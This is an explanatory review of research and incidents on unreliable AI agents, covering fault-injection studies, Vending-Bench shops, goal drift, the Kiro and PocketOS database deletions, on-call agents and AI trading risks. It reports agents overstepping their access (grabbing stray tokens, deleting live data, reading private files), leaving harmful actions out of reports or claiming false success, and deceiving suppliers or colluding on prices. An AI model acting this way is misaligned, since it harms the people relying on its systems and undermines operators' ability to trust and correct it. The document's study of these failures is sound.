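Users often wouldn't have known about such detours, because agents in the main study left about half of the medium and severe behaviours out of their final reports. Some of these were only plans or failed attempts, but agents also left out 41% of the behaviours that succeeded. In the pilot, Opus 4.8 omitted 32%. Such an omission is weak evidence of a hidden goal, since a final report usually focuses on the result, but it leaves the user unable to repair the damage.

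### Persistence and inconsistency

Jha and colleagues attribute meltdowns to over-eager attempts to complete the task, and most of their evidence fits this. The agents nearly always kept trying to do what the user had asked. Claude Code's persistence mode, which keeps an agent working until it reaches a set goal, raised the number of medium and severe behaviours in the pilot from 39 to 52. The researchers also ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and saw meltdowns at all of them. Some behaviours, such as seeking administrator rights, generally became more common as effort rose. If the agents had merely been confused, more reasoning would probably have reduced the problem.

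How agents persisted was much less predictable. In 18 runs with a missing file, GPT-5 in Claw Code read files outside the task in 12 cases, disclosed private content in six, and contacted or prepared to contact a third party in five. Some agents also undermined their own task. One failed to download a dataset, fetched a Google search page instead, split the page's code into columns as if it were data, and reported the analysis as a success.

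So these agents are only partly erratic. Their harmful actions vary, but their tendency to keep trying after an error is steady. In statistical terms, that tendency looks like bias and the choice of workaround looks like variance, though the researchers calculated neither. If an outage at a large cloud provider sent the same error to thousands of agents, most of them might start looking for a workaround at once. The study tested agents one at a time, so it doesn't show how much trouble this would cause.

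More capable models may be worse in this respect. Five of the 13 behaviours, including web searches beyond the task and attempts to get round a site's limits, became more frequent with each step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Jha and colleagues think this could be an "inverse scaling law", but they ran most models far fewer times than GPT-5 and say the evidence is limited.

Stopping agents early can prevent meltdowns, but it also ends runs that would have succeeded. Runs with meltdowns were longer on average than other runs with faults, so the researchers calculated the effect of a step limit. A limit of ten would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns but cut off 11% of the successful fault-free runs. A limit of three would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns but cut off 50% of those successful runs.

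The test conditions were also harsher than many agents will face. A real 404 or rate limit often clears up or has an acceptable workaround, but the faults in these tests usually left no legitimate way to finish the task. Jha and colleagues gave the coding agents full access to files and commands, arguing that many people run them that way. An agent with narrower permissions could not have taken some of the worst actions. The researchers call their findings a lower bound because real systems produce more kinds of fault, sometimes in combination. That is reasonable for the variety of meltdowns, but meltdowns could be much less frequent in ordinary use.

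### Running a shop for months

A test with a missing file lasts a few minutes. Backlund and Petersson (2025), founders of the company Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench*, a simulated business with a single vending machine, to test whether agents could keep to a simple job for months.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, and instructs a second agent that fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, enough for one model to cover 222 simulated days. It ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent can see only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, but it can write notes and look them up later. The researchers ran each model five times and scored it by the value of its cash and stock at the end.

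Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the nine models, averaged $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, with a worst run of $369. One person who played for five hours without preparation finished with $844. Sonnet's average was much higher, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs. One human result is not enough to show how much people's scores would vary, although the player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played.

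Most of the failed runs went wrong in much the same way. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and that morning the agent acted as if the goods had already arrived, though they were due later in the day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents strayed from the task instead.

The runs went wrong in very different ways. In Sonnet's worst run, the agent misremembered the rule about unpaid fees, tried to reach a support team that didn't exist, and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it wrote to the FBI to report a "cyber financial crime" and refused to do any more work. In one run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal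 threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A few agents recovered. An agent running Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and wrote for a while about its own despair, then noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

These agents fit the word "erratic" much better than the ones in the Cornell study. Models from three companies made the same small mistake, but their responses to it had little in common, and they abandoned the task. Harm was limited because they had so little money to lose. Sonnet had $476 left when the run ended, having spent only $24, or twelve days of fees.

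Backlund and Petersson argue that a full memory didn't cause the breakdowns. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its 30,000-token window filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before its window filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse. These results are good evidence against the idea that agents simply fail as their input grows, but they don't rule out forgetting. Old messages drop out of the window once it is full, and if something important was lost with them, one would expect a breakdown weeks later. The delivery mix-up looks more like a failure to check, though, since the agent could have looked at the inventory again that afternoon.

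A version of Claude showed some similar behaviour when it ran a real shop, a small one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the shop lost money and that Claude at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Some of the losses came simply from employees talking Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

### From breakdowns to sharp practice

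Later models do better in the simulated shop. According to Epoch AI's description of *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The headline score is an average of five runs, so it doesn't show whether the best and worst runs still differ as widely as they did in 2025.

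Managing several vending machines is harder than managing one. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark from October, has one agent supply 20 machines from a shared warehouse, at sites including factories, offices and a campus. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based stock-control program.

Andon Labs has reported misconduct in newer models that is quite different from writing to the FBI about a $2 fee. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate prices. The model also lied to a supplier about a lower offer from elsewhere. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

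Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly in a version where several agents compete. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented competing quotes and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Five days before Andon Labs published these results, according to TechFeed, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Anthropic used standard audits, which may not create the same commercial pressure.

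These agents consistently pursued profit, the goal they had been given. They deceived suppliers and rivals, but nothing in these accounts shows them hiding an aim from the people in charge, so they were neither erratic nor scheming. The results suggest that as agents get better at long tasks, some confused failures may give way to more consistent ones. But a contest scored on money encourages this behaviour, and an agent that is ruthless in a simulated market might act differently in a real one.

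### Goal drift

An agent can also move away from its instructions gradually, without any visible breakdown. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define *goal drift* as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline. They look for it when something in the agent's surroundings favours a competing goal, and after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to its own.

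The baseline matters because an agent may make poor choices from the start. Suppose an engineer tells the plant agent to protect the turbine, but first has it spend a month maximising output to pay for repairs. Afterwards, the engineer could compare its decisions with those of a copy that was never given the output target. The agent has drifted if it runs the turbine too hard and the copy doesn't, but if both do, the agent is bad at protecting the turbine.

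All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested drifted more from their goals when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when someone pressured them to change course. Some kept to their goals much better than others. The researchers also found evidence that agents become more prone to pattern-matching as their history gets longer, imitating their past actions whatever the original instruction was. This might also explain Haiku's legal threats, since each furious email gave it another to copy, but nobody has tested that.

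*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on code that Arike and colleagues published, argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. If copying is a large part of the cause, drift requires no hidden goal and need not be random. Agents with similar histories could drift in the same direction. Repeating a run from the same history might then give the same answer every time, so an operator would have to compare the agent with an earlier baseline to notice the change.

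### Has reliability kept up with ability?

The models that wrecked their vending businesses are now old, so the question is whether newer ones have become more dependable as well as more able. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers, at Princeton University, drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to choose 12 measures of four properties:

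- *Consistency*: whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- *Robustness*: whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence matches its results
- *Safety*: how often it breaks a rule, and how bad the consequences are

They used 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. To measure consistency, they ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for that task is

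outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The researchers average the scores over all tasks.

Outcome consistency is more useful than error-incoherence to an operator who wants to know whether tomorrow's run will go like today's. Error-incoherence is the random share of whatever error remains, so it can be high even when an agent rarely fails. An agent that succeeds in 99 runs out of 100 on a task has an error-incoherence of 0.99 but an outcome consistency of 0.96.

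Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy had risen much more. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Many were also sensitive to harmless changes in the wording of a request.

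Part of this plateau may come from how the reliability score is calculated. When a model that always failed a hard task starts to succeed three times out of five, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the new model. This can't explain the whole plateau, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The score also counts variation in an agent's steps and costs, which may do no harm if the result is right.

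Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%, and most models still completed nearly as many tasks as before. This doesn't contradict the Cornell study, because the two groups measured different things. The Princeton robustness score is the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, so an agent that gets around an obstacle by improper means can still earn full marks. The persistence that helps an agent recover from a failed tool call may also lead it to search through a stranger's files.

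The researchers kept safety out of the overall score so that an average would not hide rare disasters, and they found that it had improved. On the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common failure was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These agents had explicit policies to follow, whereas the Cornell agents mostly had to work out for themselves where to stop. Newer models may have become better at obeying stated rules but not at recognising unstated ones.

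The Princeton study covers only two benchmarks, each with a single harness, and it too relied on a model to judge rule-breaking. It ran each task only five times, which reveals little about rare failures. The results are still a good reason to distrust a rising accuracy score as a measure of how safely an agent can work alone. Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability as agents gain autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be very useful to a programmer who reviews every change, but it may be unacceptable working alone.

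## Agents that deleted live systems, 2025 and 2026

Most of the agents in those tests could damage only a container or an imaginary business. Companies also let agents work on *production*, the live systems their customers depend on. In December 2025 an agent at Amazon reportedly deleted part of one such system, and in April 2026 another agent deleted the main database of a small software company. Both incidents began with an ordinary repair, and no attacker was involved.

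### Amazon's Kiro tool

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its coding agent, Kiro, can change live systems as well as write code. The main account of the December 2025 incident is the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, from February 2026, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro change a service that shows customers what they are spending. Kiro determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the servers and settings the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

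Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more about the cause than about the facts. Amazon told the newspaper it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", conceding that they were, and didn't contest the deletion in its rebuttal. The sharpest factual dispute is over an earlier disruption that employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing service. In the rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".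 Both statements can be true only if an internal disruption doesn't count as affecting AWS.

Little is publicly known about the first error, because neither Amazon nor the newspaper explained what the engineers had asked Kiro to fix or what information it had about who was using the environment. Deleting and recreating an environment is a routine repair and usually harmless on a test copy. Kiro may have misread the situation, or it may have had a sensible plan that somebody let it carry out in the wrong place. Without repeated runs from the same starting point, outsiders also can't tell whether it would have made the same choice every time.

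The access problem is better documented. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions determine what the engineer's account can change, not whether Kiro must ask the engineer before acting. Amazon didn't say whether the engineer had approved the deletion or had set Kiro not to ask. If the engineer approved it, the incident looks much more like ordinary human error.

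Hardly anything amplified the fault. In a statement to The Decoder for *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon said the fault affected one of two regions in mainland China and did not affect computing, storage or databases. Affected customers couldn't check their bills, but they could still run their businesses. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted ChatGPT, Snapchat and the payment service Venmo, among others. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Conventional automation did far more damage than the agent because it failed in a system that many other services depended on.

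Recovery was slow, but it worked. AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production, along with other safeguards.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a detailed account of what happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6, which he chose because it was Anthropic's flagship model.

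The agent was working in *staging*, a separate environment where engineers try out changes, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. Without stopping to ask, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. This required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the production database within nine seconds.

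When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a language model asked why it did something can produce a plausible answer from the record of its actions, whatever the real cause was. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive commands. The rule it quoted was about git, a program that tracks versions of code, so deleting the volume violated the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording.

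In the Cornell researchers' terms, this was an accidental meltdown, because a harmless fault set it off. The agent also wrecked the system it was supposed to maintain, so it fits the description of an erratic agent, although nobody has reported whether it would do it again. Nothing in Crane's account points to a hidden goal, and the agent admitted the deletion as soon as he asked about it.

A few days later, Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane had complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but admitted that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but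 when a program sent the same request through the API, the interface for software, the deletion was immediate. Railway's chief executive had told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but according to Abdelwahab the API had always worked this way.

Many rental firms relied on the one database, which amplified the damage modestly. On Saturday morning their customers arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

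For more than a day, the fourth link, recovery, seemed to have failed too. The ordinary backups had vanished with the volume, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could retrieve the rest. It eventually recovered all the data because it keeps separate backups at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, which Crane evidently didn't know he could count on. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

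### Bad judgement or too much access?

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Gizmodo granted that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that in this case no person had. Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model's responsibility for later. Amazon, Crane and Railway all had something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro, Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway wants customers who build with agents.

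Both diagnoses of the PocketOS deletion are right, in that fixing either problem would have saved the database. It would have survived if the agent had asked about the credentials, if the token had covered only web addresses, or if the API had waited 48 hours before deleting it. Asking which problem was the single cause is therefore partly asking who should be liable. The two diagnoses are more useful for predicting what will happen when agents improve.

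Some independent evidence suggests that the model's judgement was a problem. About two months before the deletion, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission and had shown "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use, as quoted by NDTV. The American Bazaar reported that in one of Anthropic's tests, the model used a GitHub token that was not its own. The search for a token at PocketOS was therefore probably not a one-off. The model may have combined a stable tendency to get around obstacles with an unpredictable choice of what to delete. Anthropic rated the overall risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible", which a small company's lost database doesn't contradict.

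In other cases, the conditions the agent worked in seem to have contributed to the failure. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Code erased a website's live environment, including years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update the site. He had made a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, so the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. AWS support helped him restore the data. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which removed checks that should have stopped it.

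In a dispute about outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon described a case in which an AI tool took inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki and an engineer followed it. Having a person between the tool and the live system did not stop the error. Amazon again concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error spread too far. But this conclusion had apparently been open to dispute inside the company. According to Nolan, CNBC reported that an internal document had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting the document was written for.

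If access is the main problem, a mistake by a more capable agent should be about as dangerous as one by a weaker agent, because the same token can delete the same database. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but the worst outcome would stay as bad until somebody changed the permissions or the backups. It could get worse if companies give agents wider access because they perform well.

If the agent's judgement was at fault, better models could make such deletions either less or more likely, depending on what was wrong with it. An agent that deletes a disk because it hasn't read the documentation should improve as models get better at checking facts. But if it deletes the disk because it won't stop at an obstacle, greater skill may make it more dangerous, since it will find more access tokens and more ways to use them. Crane stressed that he had paid for the best model available. That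 counts against the view that a better model is all a company needs, though one incident can't show whether a cheaper model would have been safer.

The two diagnoses also overlap more than the companies' dispute suggests. Before agents, a forgotten token in an unrelated file was dangerous mainly if an intruder found it. An agent that searches every file for a way to finish its task can find that token and use it to gain access that nobody meant to grant. A more capable agent can find more ways in, so its access grows even if nobody changes its permissions.

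A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer incidents, because a company may give a more reliable model more work. Suppose a model wrongly deletes something once in 10,000 tasks and its successor does so once in 100,000. If the company responds by giving the successor 20 times as many tasks, the number of wrong deletions doubles. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but published no figures with that claim. It had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

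### A lost television season, and the missing numbers

Unless new evidence emerges, the deletion of the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, should not count as an agent incident. In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the season. Foreign outlets repeated the story, including in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, denied it. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4's investigation found that the show was lost through human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 still had the raw footage, but had to postpone the premiere to 2027 while editors cut the season again.

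A tally of such incidents would be unreliable. A deletion makes better news if an AI did it, which inflates the count, but companies can also keep their failures quiet, which lowers it. The Kiro incident became public because employees talked to a newspaper, and the PocketOS deletion became public because an angry founder posted about it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, drew on press reports for its PocketOS entry, so it has the same gaps.

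An even bigger gap is the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Two deletions in a thousand comparable repairs would be alarming, while two in a hundred million might be better than human engineers manage. Nobody outside the companies can tell which rate is closer to the truth, because the companies haven't published how often agents change live systems or how often people doing the same work delete the wrong thing. Two well-documented incidents show that the chain can start in ordinary commercial use, but they are almost no help in estimating how often it does.

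The harm was also recoverable in every case. AWS restored its service, Railway found the data, and Grigorev got his database back. These incidents therefore provide no direct evidence about agents that cause irreversible damage. But the PocketOS backups came close enough to failing that Crane believed three months of records were gone.

### Agents as first responders to outages

Both agents were doing maintenance that could have waited. Some engineers now want agents to handle emergencies. At most software companies, people take turns being "on call", ready to respond to alarms at any hour. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) proposes giving that job to agents, which would investigate every alert, fix what they could, and page an engineer only when stuck. Many repairs would reach the engineer as proposed code changes to accept or reject, but others could run automatically. Tane is building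 a product to do this.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, replied in August 2026 with *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on his blog Surfing Complexity. He treats running a computer system as a control problem, in which a person or program must keep acting to hold the system in a healthy state. Under Ashby's law, a controller must be more complex to cope with a wider range of states, so a capable agent could, in principle, handle outages that a simple script can't. But a more complex controller is harder for people to understand, and they may have to understand it quickly when it fails. Hochstein compares this to the Air France flight 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to which the unexpected behaviour of complex control systems contributed.

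He expects agents to fix many outages, and to do so they will need permission to act without waiting for a person. Eventually, he expects, they will face a fault too complicated for them. Tane assumes that the agents will recognise this and page somebody. Hochstein fears that they will try a repair, make things worse, and try again, so that engineers join late and have to deal with both the original fault and everything the agents have changed. He can even imagine engineers having to stop agents that keep attempting repairs while they work.

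Abdelwahab similarly wrote that agents using Railway tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse, whereas a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help. He gave no figures, and Crane's account mentions no further damage after the deletion. But in the Cornell tests, agents showed much the same persistence after far smaller faults.

An agent in this role could affect all four links of the pathway. It starts work when something is already broken, the condition that set off meltdowns in the laboratory. It needs broad permissions because nobody knows in advance which part will fail. If it works for a cloud provider, thousands of other businesses may depend on the systems it repairs. It is also part of the recovery. At AWS in December, engineers could treat the deletion as a fault and start fixing it, but when the repair agent causes the fault, the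 people who would normally catch its error may still be asleep.

Correlated failure is another danger, though Hochstein doesn't discuss it. If on-call agents at hundreds of companies share a model that tends to respond to errors by restarting everything, a cloud provider could face all those restarts while trying to recover. Human engineers would probably make mistakes at different times and in different ways.

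The case for quick repairs is still strong, because every hour of an outage can do harm and engineers woken at night also make mistakes. Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, and he gives no example of a cloud outage that has unfolded this way. A reader of his post worried that agents might keep a service running by treating the symptoms, while the underlying fault grew and became much harder to diagnose.

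Companies already use agents as first responders, with varying amounts of human approval. *Claude on call*, by an engineer at Anthropic, describes one such arrangement. Claude investigates failures in the systems that test and build the company's code, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It usually proposes a fix as a code change, which an engineer reviews before release. A separate agent with more freedom uses the engineer's own permissions to automatically raise or lower the share of traffic that receives a new feature. Like Kiro, it is an extension of its operator, but turning a feature back down is much easier than restoring a deleted environment.

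AWS itself now sells an agent for responding to incidents, which it describes as part of a class of systems that run "without constant human oversight". It is unclear from this description whether the agent may carry out repairs without approval. Customers who tried an early version reported that it identified the root cause correctly up to 94% of the time. Even at that rate, about one diagnosis in 17 would be wrong. If an engineer reviews the diagnosis first, a wrong one may waste only a few minutes, but an agent with permission to act on it could cause a second outage while trying to end the first.

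## Finance: from faulty trading programs to AI trading agents

Attempted repairs have made failures worse in finance before. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, was flooding the exchanges with unwanted orders. Engineers tried to stop it, but one of their fixes spread the fault to seven more servers. In about 45 minutes, the firm made trades that cost it over $460 million.

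### Knight Capital

The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Its code still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

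In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a kind of software switch, that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August seven servers handled their orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer register that it had finished. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

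Knight's staff had several chances to catch the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally didn't read such messages. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor raised an alarm. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

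The program had no goal of its own. It made the same mistake with every order it received, so it wasn't erratic either. The Knight case still shows how much an ordinary error can cost when a program has authority to trade and nobody can stop it quickly.

Knight bore most of the loss. Its orders made up more than half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, so some other investors paid too much or sold for too little, while others gained. Knight ran short of capital and merged with another firm the following year. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. The incident was costly but came nowhere near causing lasting disorder in the financial system.

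### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, prices fell sharply across the US stock market, although no single firm's program had broken. According to a joint report US regulators published that September, a fund company had used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. As prices dropped, many other firms' automated systems paused, leaving few buyers. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, but most prices recovered within about half an hour.

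Testing each program separately would probably not have prevented this, because the trouble came from how they interacted. Prices recovered because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares fell, and investors with cash could see that the prices were absurd. For a crash to last, something has to keep those investors from buying or force other owners to keep selling.

### A version with AI agents

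Suppose an AI company releases an update that makes its model misread one kind of notice about government debt as a warning of default. Agents at dozens of banks and funds run on the model and have authority to trade, so they all sell government bonds on the same morning. Other funds have borrowed to buy those bonds, and as prices fall, their lenders demand more *margin*, cash held as security against losses. The funds sell bonds to raise the cash, which pushes prices down further. Eventually some funds can't pay, and the losses reach the clearing houses and payment systems that other firms rely on to settle debts. If those stopped working for weeks, it would be a catastrophe.

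Faulty updates have already disrupted many organisations at once, though not through trading agents. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) mentions one that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argues that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before. A shared update matters more in this scenario than an unpredictable model does, because if each agent misread different notices at different times, many of their mistaken trades would cancel out.

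Some agents in finance can already act without human approval. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another UK regulator, published in October 2026. Among respondents to the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers financial services in general, so we can't tell from these figures how many agents can place trades.

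Firms also depend on a few AI companies. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites an estimate that three providers received 88% of business spending on AI models in late 2025. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr has warned about traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data. But nobody has published figures on how much trading depends on any one model.

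Forced or automatic selling is the best-documented link. Kohli recalls that in October 1987 investors managed $60–90 billion using formulas that triggered share sales as prices fell, and that in August 2007 computer-driven funds with similar holdings all reduced them at the same time. In September 2022 British pension funds had to sell government bonds to meet demands for cash, until the Bank of England began buying them. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that selling by indebted hedge funds seems to have contributed to a recent rise in French government borrowing costs, with limited effects on other markets.

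The idea that AI agents could cause margin or payment systems to fail remains conjecture, and central banks have strong tools to prevent it, as the Bank's purchases in 2022 showed. Speed could make those tools harder to use. Barr also warned that agents might move deposits out of a weak bank faster than the bank could respond. Most of the links in the chain have precedents in conventional finance, but there is no documented case of an AI agent setting off the whole chain.

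### Official warnings, and two kinds of bad trading

In her June 2026 speech at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal, Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She thought the danger would be greater if their objectives drifted "from original goals or public policy objectives". Drifting from the goal a firm set is a different problem from conflicting with public policy. An agent that dumps bonds in a crisis may be doing exactly what its firm wants, even if a central bank would prefer it to wait.

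In an earlier speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (May 2024), Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned of two separate dangers. Trading agents built on neural networks could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and the agents' incentives could conflict with the public good. Either danger could lead to the same harm. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* quotes his concern that some programs could learn behaviour "which actively amplifies shocks", which a program might do because it is profitable.

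Later warnings often group several dangers together. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that in November Hall warned of agents colluding, amplifying volatility and threatening liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers. Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026) describes a speech in which Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, grouped volatility with concentration and market abuse. Breeden warned about deception as well as herding. According to the Chinese-language news report *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (信報財經新聞, 2026), she compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched.

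Supervisors have good reason to worry about all of these, since each could damage a market. But collusion is a coherent strategy, like the price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulated shops, so evidence of it is not evidence of erratic behaviour. One clue to which is happening is whether the firm running the agent profits. Erratic trading will usually lose the firm money, which gives it a strong reason to intervene, while collusion makes the firm money, so it may be slow to investigate.

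Herding can occur without erratic behaviour or a hidden goal. Each agent may be sensibly protecting its own client, and the harm arises only because many do so at once. A supervisor who examined one agent at a time might therefore find nothing wrong. According to Business Quarter, the committee judged in November that widespread use of agents could put pressure on markets even if each system worked as intended.

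These warnings are mainly about how firms might use agents in future. Breeden said trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, citing a practitioners' review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. Business Quarter reports that a year later the Financial Policy Committee still considered agents to be in limited use in systemically important functions. Language models are also far too slow for the high-speed trading of 2010, although an agent could write or adjust the faster programs that do it.

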